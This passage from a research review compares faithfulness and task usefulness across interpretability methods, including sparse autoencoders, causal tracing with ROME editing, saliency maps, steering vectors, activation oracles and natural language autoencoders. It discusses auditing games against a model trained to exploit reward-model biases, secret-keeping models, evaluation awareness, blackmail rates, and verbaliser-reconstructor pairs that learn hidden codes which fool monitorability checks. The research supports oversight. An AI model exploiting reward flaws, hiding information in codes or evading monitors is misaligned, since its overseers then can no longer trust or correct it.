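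The fifth test measures feature absorption, which helps to explain why the rankings differ. Every pig is a mammal, so an accurate dictionary would activate both a "mammal" feature and a "pig" feature when the text mentions a pig. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *C²R* that the usual sparsity rules favour a less accurate arrangement. Suppose the two features are perpendicular and have strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. A single merged feature can produce the same activation with a strength of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². The merged version is sparser, so training favours it, and the "mammal" feature is then active for most mammals but not for pigs. A Matryoshka autoencoder is less able to merge the features this way, because the first part of its dictionary has little room for a separate "pig" feature.

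Dictionary size produced a similar conflict. When Karvonen and colleagues enlarged the dictionaries from about 4,000 features to 65,000, reconstruction generally improved, but most designs got worse at removing bias and showed more absorption. The Matryoshka design generally got better at removing bias, and its absorption increased only slightly.

Two of the five results now look doubtful. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the benchmark's scores on artificial activations made from known features. A perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation with how well an autoencoder recovered the true features was +0.65 when ten features were deleted but −0.64 when 500 were deleted. TPP had almost no correlation with feature recovery when ten were deleted. With 500 deletions, both scores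 also fell as autoencoders trained on a real model learned more. Chanin recommends against using either score.

That leaves causal editing, absorption and the single-feature test. Causal editing gave nearly the same score on repeated runs, but Chanin could not check it against known features because the test needs a real language model. The audit did not cover absorption. The single-feature test tracked true quality fairly well, but Karvonen and colleagues had already found that it barely separates the designs. Matryoshka's advantage also depends on the model, since its lead on SCR did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

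*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides better evidence. It compared five designs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit, which picks features one at a time by choosing whichever best fits what remains of the activation, reconstructed well without learning the true features. The test may favour Matryoshka autoencoders, because about two thirds of the known features belong to hierarchies like the one for pigs and mammals, which Matryoshka training is meant to capture. Still, the result suggests that in SAEBench, reconstruction conflicts with both accuracy and usefulness more than those two conflict with each other.

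The conflict may also be avoidable. Jin and colleagues added a penalty that discourages an autoencoder from spreading one concept over several similar features. Their autoencoders reconstructed as well as ordinary ones and roughly matched the Matryoshka design on SCR and TPP. Their lower absorption is more convincing than their SCR and TPP results, given Chanin's audit, although the Matryoshka design still had the least absorption.

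### Readable features and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three models and ranked them in two ways. One ranking used the accuracy with which a language model could predict a feature's activity from a written description. The other used AxBench's steering score. The study measured agreement over all 4,005 pairs of autoencoders:

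agreement = share of pairs that both scores put in the same order − share that they put in opposite orders

The result was 0.30, which means the two scores disagreed on about 35% of pairs. Agreement was highest, at 0.54, among autoencoders with about 50 active features. Among those with about 520, it was −0.22, but there were too few autoencoders to distinguish this from zero.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering by 53% on average compared with the best existing selection method, and the association with readability disappeared. A likely reason is that a feature's inputs differ from its effect on the output, a distinction Arad, Mueller and Belinkov stressed. The study meets most of the standard for a real disagreement, but its readability score does not test faithfulness to the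 model, since Heap and colleagues showed that features of a random network can score about as well.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared a causal test of the model's computation with a practical task. The test, causal tracing, looks for the layers that hold a fact. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle". In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations around one layer and measures how much of the probability returns:

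tracing effect = probability with the layer restored − probability with the noise alone

The task was to make the model state a false fact in place of a true one. An editing method called ROME does this by changing the weights of one layer, which its creators chose partly from causal tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to test whether tracing a particular fact helps to choose the layer for editing that fact.

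The tracing effect did not help predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages exaggerate the failure a little. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of selected layers, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than about an additional 3% of the variation. It did best when the editing task copied the tracing test by training the model to give the right answer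 despite the noise. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing where a model stores a fact is a different problem from editing that fact. Information builds up across many layers, and an edit at one layer may override what the others contribute, so the layer that holds a fact need not be the best place to change it. This conflict is stronger than the ones between autoencoders because causal tracing intervenes on the model's computation. However, causal tracing ranks layers, not rival interpretability methods.

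Later studies complicate this result without overturning it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a single attention head where an edit works as well as fine-tuning the entire model, even though the evidence that the behaviour is located there does not hold up. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where a behaviour comes from.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison on models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing success were strongly correlated across the layers of one model, LLaDA (0.98), but much less so in another, Dream (0.33). These correlations compare whole layers, so even LLaDA's does not show that tracing an individual fact would help to edit it.

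Part of the problem may be that tracing is unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three differently worded prompts and got layers 16, 12 and 20. Three prompts are only an illustration, but a measure that changes this much with the wording could not reliably predict the best layer, even if facts had a fixed place in the model.

### Heatmaps and the people who use them

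Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, studied whether saliency maps (heatmaps) help people judge an image classifier's answers. They showed 320 people photographs with the classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

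The study compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores that researchers often used to judge heatmaps. All three check whether the heatmap overlaps a box a person drew around the object. The correlations between people's accuracy and these scores were only 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, on everyday photographs. They were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on photographs of dog breeds, and for a second method, Extremal Perturbation, on both sets of photographs.

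These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. A box around the object marks what a human would look at. If a classifier recognised huskies by the snow behind them, an accurate heatmap would highlight the snow and score badly. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated the correlations only on photographs the classifier had labelled correctly, so the results do not show whether a heatmap with a good score helps people catch mistakes.

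One group in the experiment saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier, so these heatmaps could be faithful to the classifier only by coincidence. The table shows people's average accuracy on a mixture of ordinary photographs and ones altered to fool the classifier.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
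|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap from the object finder | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday photographs, the differences between the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant. On dogs, people who saw the object finder's heatmaps did significantly better than those who saw Extremal Perturbation's. The object finder has no connection to the classifier, yet it matched or beat methods designed to explain it. This is probably because the explanatory heatmaps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong, so people can't use them to tell which it is. The training photographs helped with everyday objects, because people could see when an example looked different from the photograph in question, but they helped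 less with breeds that look almost identical.

### Comparisons across models and studies

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained autoencoders on three networks' outputs for 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. The networks were BiomedParse, which is made for medical images, DINOv3, which is general-purpose, and a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. Depending on their settings, the autoencoders explained 89–94% of the variation in BiomedParse's outputs and 59–92% of the variation in the random copy's. When Wesp and colleagues used the autoencoders' features to recognise anatomy, those from the random copy had an AUC of only 0.61–0.65. The original outputs of the two trained networks each had an AUC of about 0.91, and the autoencoders' features kept 90% and 93% of that at the best settings.

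This is good evidence against using reconstruction as a stand-in for usefulness, but it compares different networks rather than different methods for explaining the same network. An autoencoder can describe the random copy accurately and still be useless for recognising a liver, because the copy never learned anything about livers. In a less extreme example, DINOv3's autoencoders explained only 65–84% of the variation but classified better than BiomedParse's.

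There is a looser contrast between two findings on language models. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, SAE features were generally no better than single neurons at isolating the variables that researchers had specified, yet SAEs helped to extract secrets in experiments by Cywiński and colleagues. These findings are compatible because a guesser only needs a list of features that hints at the secret, while the benchmark requires features that control a particular step in the computation. The secret-extraction experiments also did not test neurons, so they provide no second ranking to compare with the benchmark's. In AuditBench, SAEs gave investigators little benefit, so those results do not suggest a conflict between the two criteria.

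### When a measurement predicts success

The two kinds of score can also agree. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, wanted to know in advance which concepts a steering vector can control, and at which layer. The predictor uses the logit lens:

output alignment = share of prompts on which the logit lens ranks the correct next token first

Billa tested 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, on five models. The correlation between a concept's highest alignment at any layer and its largest steering effect was 0.86–0.91. Steering worked well for continents, which had an alignment of about 0.7, but hardly worked for concepts based on odd and even numbers, which mostly had alignments below 0.05. Billa also steered Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris. Steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at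 layer 13, where the alignment was zero, had no effect.

The accuracy of a trained probe did not predict where steering would work. A probe could classify with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for a probe is often a poor one for steering. Output alignment better predicts where steering works because a steering vector changes the answer only if its effect reaches the model's final output step, and the logit lens applies that same step to earlier layers.

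Concepts with almost no alignment also have almost no steering effect, which inflates the overall correlation. Among concepts with an alignment above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 on two of the smaller models, although it was at least 0.84 on three others. When Billa compared concepts whose prompts differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. For geography, the method chose a layer where steering had 0.1% of the effect it had at the best layer. All the main tests used single-token answers, so they do not show whether the measure would predict steering towards a trait like honesty.

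Output alignment measures the model, not an explanation, so this is only indirect evidence that faithful explanations are useful. The table lists the cases roughly in order of how well they meet the standard for comparing the two criteria, with the case of agreement last.

| Methods or items compared | Faithfulness ranking, or nearest measure | Task ranking | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of GPT-2 autoencoder (Deshpande) | Equal on reconstruction; ordinary kind better at preserving one behaviour | Other kind better for new probes | The same total error falls in different places |
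| Seven autoencoder designs (Karvonen and colleagues) | Matryoshka fifth on reconstruction at high sparsity | Matryoshka first on five of eight tests, two of them unreliable | Sparsity rewards merged concepts |
| 90 autoencoders (Wang and colleagues) | Ranked by accuracy of feature descriptions | Only weakly similar for steering | Descriptions depend on inputs, steering on outputs |
| Layers of GPT-J (Hase and colleagues) | Ranked by causal tracing | Almost unrelated for editing | An edit can override information from other layers |
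| Image heatmaps (Nguyen and colleagues) | Object finder last by design | Object finder equal to or better than the others | Heatmaps often mark the object whether or not the label is right |
| Autoencoders on trained and random image networks (Wesp and colleagues) | Overlapping reconstruction scores | Random network far behind | The random network learned nothing about anatomy |
| SAE features, across separate studies | No better than neurons at isolating variables | Helpful for extracting secrets, little help in AuditBench | The models, questions and rival methods differ |
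| Concepts to steer (Billa) | Ranked by output alignment | Similar for steering | Steering works through the same output step |

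## How should written explanations of a model's activations be judged?

The two criteria conflict for activation verbalisers, which are language models that turn activations into English. A verbaliser's description can help an auditor find a hidden motive even if most of its statements are false or impossible to check. This is partly because of how researchers train verbalisers.

### Learning to answer questions about activations

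An activation oracle learns from questions whose answers researchers already know. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the target model is given a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer) to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about the target model's tone. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it receives. This last kind needs no labels, so the examples can be made from any text.

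The oracle's prompt contains the question and a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each of the target's activations at its placeholder, scaled to match the size of the oracle's own activation there. They then fine-tune the oracle to answer correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on activations from ordinary models, then tested them on Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping models. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat the best method of any kind.

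One weakness of oracles is that the question can suggest the answer. An oracle that says "yes" when asked whether the model thinks its user is Russian may only be guessing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the score by ten percentage points. When they asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it made up a story about memorable brand names.

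### Learning to describe activations by rebuilding them

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) receives no question. Its two parts, the verbaliser that describes an activation in four or five short passages and the reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from them, both start as copies of the target model. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read unfinished texts and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one stopped. Both copies learned from these guesses. The main training then rewards close reconstruction, and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

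FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

It rose from 0.3–0.4 after the preliminary training to 0.6–0.8 by the end. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers, although one improved only from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five.

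There is also some causal evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house".

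The main practical evidence is a replay of the 2025 auditing game, in which an NLA gave the auditing agent an uplift of at least nine percentage points. To win, the agent had to discover that the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that called this a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on similarly general data did not reliably help. The NLA helped the agent find the motive behind the model's odd habits, but not many more of the habits themselves. The NLA also had to read a layer just before the middle of the model, because NLAs for a later layer described individual habits but not the motive.

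Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions contain many false claims about the text, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The descriptions are more reliable on general themes than on details. For example, the NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true, so Anthropic reads the descriptions for themes and tries to confirm its findings in other ways.

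### Why a false description can pass the round trip

Šekrst and Geld argue that the round trip from activation to text and back is a poor test of whether the text is true, because rebuilding an activation only requires identifying it. To show this, they divide a description into two parts. Suppose it says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, one could replace the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction.

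In an extreme case, the whole description could be a code. Imagine an NLA that only has to handle 1,000 activations, each a vector of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another. Activation 417 is one of 40 that occur when the model adds two numbers. For vectors of length 1,

squared error = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

If the description is only that the model is adding two numbers, the reconstructor cannot identify which of the 40 activations it refers to. Its best output is their average direction, which has a cosine similarity of 1/√40, or 0.158, with each of them. But during training, the pair could come to use a sentence about a sailor only for activation 417.

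| Description of activation 417 | True? | Activations it is used for | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model is adding two numbers" | Yes | 40 | 1.68 |
| "The model is adding 212 and 279" | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| "The user is a sailor called Marlow" | No | 1 | 0 |

The sentence about Marlow scores as well as the precise true description and much better than the vague one. Real activations from similar texts resemble one another, so with them a vague description would score higher than it does here. A false sentence used for only one activation would still score higher than the vague one.

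Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. It is weaker evidence against codes like the one in the example, because a French translation would still mention a sailor called Marlow.

### More informative, with more invented details

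Many false claims resemble the truth. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA's description gave the real name as "Kristopher Ellis" and then as "Tracy Ellzell". Both are wrong, but they convey that the text is revealing somebody's real name, and the second looks a little like the right one.

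Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and measured usefulness and accuracy separately. To test usefulness, they took pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A language model had to say who lent the book, using only a description of an activation. They compared its answers when it had the right text's description and when it had the other text's:

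separation = log(probability of the correct answer with the right description / probability with the other description)

A description that says only that somebody lent a book would score zero. Early in training, average separation rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4. Before this rise, the right description typically made the correct answer two to three times as probable as the other description did. Afterward, it made the correct answer three to eleven times as probable.

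Another judge compared each claim with the source text. Unsupported and contradicted claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They made up 76–93% of all claims in the descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released. Yet readers of those descriptions could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

A claim counts as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it, so even a correct report from the NLA that Claude was planning to write "rabbit" would probably count as unsupported. The 76–93% is therefore not the rate at which the descriptions are wrong about the model, but it does show that a reader cannot take the details literally.

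Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the verbaliser correctly describes it as horizontal. This eliminates half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the verbaliser gets no reward for the description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. Knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps, because a noisy point between "right" and "up" must have come from "right". The verbaliser's reward depends on how much its description helps across many levels of noise.

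The table compares the two kinds of training. The behaviour score is an F1 score for predicting whether the model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification, and it penalises both misses and false alarms.

| Model | Training | Properties of the text identified | Behaviour score | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 74.9 | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9 | 71.9% |
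| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 82.4 | 77.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8 | 60.8% |
| Apertus-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 73.6 | 81.3% |
| Apertus-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6 | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions are about as useful as the earlier ones and contain fewer made-up details, but the text still doesn't support most of their claims. The new reward, like the old one, is for predicting activations, so it doesn't require the claims to be true.

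A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this for the last 50 steps of training, using a language model judge to check claims against the text. Accuracy improved substantially, but the NLA became worse at reporting concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge can check only claims about the text, so the reward does not directly improve claims about the model's reasoning.

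Bazzani and Mossing also found that an NLA can become less useful as its reconstruction improves. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing which technique the model had used on a maths problem and when a book was written. The descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words, so no single stopping point was best for every test.

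### Changing one claim at a time

A more precise test is to change one claim in a description and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested 1,517 specific claims this way, using a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. Paraphrasing a description had little effect on the reconstruction, but masking its content words ruined it. The reconstructor evidently relied on the general subject rather than the details.

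The 2.1% is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control where a topic was known to be in the activation, a similar test recovered it only 28% of the time. If the main test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5%, which is still low.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the truth of every claim was known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed codes like the one about Marlow, in which the reconstruction depended on a false word. Dingeto confirmed this with a second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser. With this reconstructor, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23% in the parts of the descriptions that carried codes, while true claims continued to matter. These are toy models, and Dingeto attributes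 the released NLA's low score mainly to details missing from the activation, not to codes.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes identification, which is matching a description to the right activation, from discrimination, which is telling a true description of that activation from a false one. Denamganaï tested both by running rival descriptions through the reconstructor of a released natural language autoencoder and checking which result was closer to the real activation. Descriptions of the right activation came closer than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the rival was the same description with one claim changed, for example from trademark law to copyright law, the original came closer only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% confidence interval was 47–73%, which includes the 50% expected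 by chance.

Changing one claim in an explanation increased the reconstruction's error by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that changed no claims increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

The 60.2% is harder to interpret than the angles because Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true. Lek and colleagues found that the text did not support 93% of the claims made by Anthropic's released NLA for the same Qwen model. Some comparisons were therefore probably between two false claims, and a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer either. The small angles still show that the reconstructor's output barely changes when the claim changes.

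Dingeto's solution, called RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. During training, small linear classifiers predict chosen facts from the target's activations, and the target learns to keep those facts readable. A separate probe can then check a description's claims about them. In a small Pythia model, this probe distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. When an adversary edited false descriptions to improve their reconstruction scores, the AUC was 0.95 with RECAP and 0.51 without it. Developers would have to choose the facts in advance and have labels for them, which would be difficult for a motive that nobody suspects.

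### Do verbalisers reveal more than the text does?

Even a true description is of little use if the auditor could have learned the same thing by reading the input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older verbalisers. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary model's prompt, and latent interpretation tuning (LIT) is the question-answering method that activation oracles build on. In a standard benchmark, the verbalisers answer questions such as what the currency is of a country mentioned in the input. Li and colleagues also gave a language model the input and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this model got 64% right, the same as LIT and well above Patchscopes at 38%. With a Ministral model, it did better than both.

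The researchers then trained target models on facts about invented people that the verbalisers had never seen. When the facts fitted the associations of a person's name, LIT identified the person's country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the facts among the people and to zero when they used invented countries, so the verbaliser was apparently guessing from the name.

In the reverse experiment, the verbaliser had learned the invented facts but the target had not, so the target's activations could not have contained them. LIT still gave the "correct" favourite food 45% of the time, though luck explains some of this because there were at most ten possible answers.

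Newer verbalisers do better. The activation oracles recovered secrets that only the fine-tuned targets had learned. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and an essay writer's native language. Qwen was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document, with almost all of 32 wordings of the question. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model had but could not report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not need the NLA for questions like these.

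The Haiku audit raises a similar question about where the information came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the verbaliser from a copy of the misaligned model, which had learned about the reward-model flaws from its training documents. When the verbaliser described a chocolate recipe as a known bias, it might have read this from the activation or supplied it from its own memory. Either source is useful to the auditor, because the copy's memory is also evidence of what the misaligned model learned. But if the explanation came from memory, it does not show that the misaligned model was thinking about reward models when it wrote the recipe.

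### Suggesting hypotheses for other methods to test

Defenders of NLAs can accept much of this criticism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to suggest explanations that researchers then test by other means. A false suggestion wastes some time but does no lasting harm if the test is good.

In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492, but the model ignored the result and correctly reported 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers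 confirmed this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an answer.

One reply is that researchers could have guessed these explanations from the behaviour alone. A model that answers English prompts in Russian may well have learned from mismatched translations, and one that ignores a wrong result has probably done the sum itself. CHIVE, which found no benefit from NLAs in its test, showed that older Claude models could often guess the cause in published cases like these. A tool for suggesting hypotheses should have to beat that baseline. A published success also does not show how many wrong suggestions the tool made alongside it.

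The Haiku audit is the best evidence on the other side, because agents without the NLA almost never found the motive even though they could question the model freely. The comparison may slightly favour the NLA, since the researchers changed the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals. They thought the earlier rules had undervalued such evidence, and they checked the new grader against their own judgements.

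Šekrst and Geld raise a different objection, that auditors often lack the independent test where they need it most. Researchers could search the training data to explain the Russian answers, but they cannot observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that NLA descriptions mention testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often when prompts are more realistic or when the researchers steer the model away from evaluation awareness. This is good evidence that the NLA detects something related to testing, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the same pattern could appear if the activation only recorded the artificial style of the prompts.

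They propose reporting what identifies an activation separately from claims about what the activation does, and treating those claims as hypotheses until an intervention supports them. Researchers could edit a claim, run the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rhyming experiment. If the edit does not change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score does not support the claim.

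Even a successful intervention may not show that a description's wording is accurate. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered with the difference, which made the model give odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld agree that the activation influences the choice, but argue that steering would have the same effect if the activation represented the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

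## What are the arguments for putting one criterion first?

Researchers have argued, mostly in essays from 2025 and 2026, over whether usefulness or faithfulness should come first. The "pragmatic" and "ambitious" camps agree on more than those labels suggest. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe fully reverse-engineering networks as one bet among several and do not want that work to stop. Gao, who defends that goal, agrees that a field needs good empirical feedback. The two camps disagree about which feedback to trust and where the next researcher should put their effort.

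### Illusory and unimportant insights

Sam Marks of Anthropic, whose team ran the 2025 auditing game, argues for practical tasks because of two fears. The first is that an insight may be illusory, like the saliency maps that looked just as convincing for a network with random weights. Researchers now know to compare against a random network, but they devised that control only after the maps had misled people. Each new kind of claim needs its own controls, and working them out takes time.

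Marks also worries about insights that are true but unimportant. Suppose someone discovers that a rounding problem makes GPT-2's input vector for the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times as long as it should be, with no noticeable effect on the output. The finding would pass any control because it is true, but nobody could use it.

Marks proposes practical tasks as a guard against both. Marks reasons that an illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it, so a method that solves a problem no other method can solve probably rests on something real. The problem can be artificial, as long as every method gets the same data and the same access to the model. Marks compares the situation with the search for a truth serum. Neuroscientists have learned a great deal about the brain, but as far as Marks knows, no drug based on their work does the job better than alcohol. Even a small direct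 comparison with alcohol would give some idea of how close they are to beating it, which a count of their discoveries would not.

The premise is weak because practical use often fails to expose false explanations. People judged photographs about as well, and sometimes better, with heatmaps from a program that never used the classifier. Auditing agents did better with descriptions full of invented details.

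The comparison also depends on knowing the best alternative method. SHIFT, which Marks helped to develop, stopped a classifier of professions from relying on gender. This looked like a clear win until somebody tried deleting the gendered words instead. Failures are easier to interpret than successes. When SAE probes lost a comparison that their developers expected them to win, researchers learned something they could not have learned from reconstruction scores.

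### What does an approximation error mean?

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now regrets how it measured progress. The team hoped SAEs would lead to a readable account of any activation. Better designs lowered the error at a given sparsity, but the team says it learned little in the first six months about whether that hope was realistic.

Nobody knew what a given error meant. An error of zero would be ideal, but nobody expects one. If the error fell from 15% to 12%, researchers would have no way to tell what the improvement allowed them to do, and there is no threshold below which a tool becomes reliable. The team concludes that even the most ambitious reverse-engineering should be judged by its results on tasks.

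The team applies the same rule to single findings. It would rather hear that steering with a vector made from prompts about evaluation increases the model's rate of blackmail than that a feature is causally meaningful and seems to represent evaluation awareness. Even a sceptic who accepts none of the field's concepts can check the claim about blackmail.

The argument is partly about time, because the team wants research to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five. It would want measurable steps even on a longer schedule, because it thinks most long-term progress consists of them.

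*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) replies that proxy tasks do not avoid the problem, because researchers care about a proxy for what it implies about some other situation, usually a future model. Success on the proxy carries over only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also have solved the proxy but would fail on the real goal. The probe for chemicals in the example of the refusing model had this fault, since it predicted refusals well only until users stopped mentioning chemicals.

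The experiments partly support each side. Reconstruction scores have been poor predictors of usefulness, and sometimes of accuracy too, so the team was right to distrust them. But these scores only compare activations, so their failures are much weaker evidence against tests that intervene on the model's computation. Task scores can be just as hard to interpret. In the submarine experiment, one tool gave very different scores to models that behaved almost identically, and nobody could say which of those scores predicts success on a natural behaviour.

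### Actionability

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) broaden the practical criterion. They call work actionable if its findings lead someone to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability. For example, a developer might remove harmful training examples, or a doctor might overrule a diagnosis. They grade work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well someone has tested whether the action helps. A paper that offers only the hope of informing safety research scores low on both.

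They partly blame incentives. In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat established benchmarks, but interpretability researchers can publish a method because it is new, and they often compare it only with other interpretability methods. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

Orgad and colleagues keep faithfulness as one criterion among several. Researchers who claim to have found the comparison step in a model's sorting algorithm should be able to intervene on it to swap two chosen items in the output without affecting unrelated abilities. Orgad and colleagues also make a version of Marks's argument that a finding that supports a real action is less likely to be an artefact of one analysis.

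The history of fact editing weakens that last claim. Orgad and colleagues list fact editing among the successes, and the editing method ROME does work. But causal tracing, which guided ROME's design, turned out to hardly help predict where an edit will succeed, so ROME's success does not confirm the insight behind it.

Findings can also become useful only later. The discovery of the two attention heads that continue repeated sequences influenced the design of Mamba, a later type of language model. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the same discovery with improving two other designs. The discovery probably had no practical application when it was made. Orgad and colleagues accept such delays and call exploratory work essential. They want the field to track what its findings make possible, without requiring every paper to have a use.

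### Models that behave the same for different reasons

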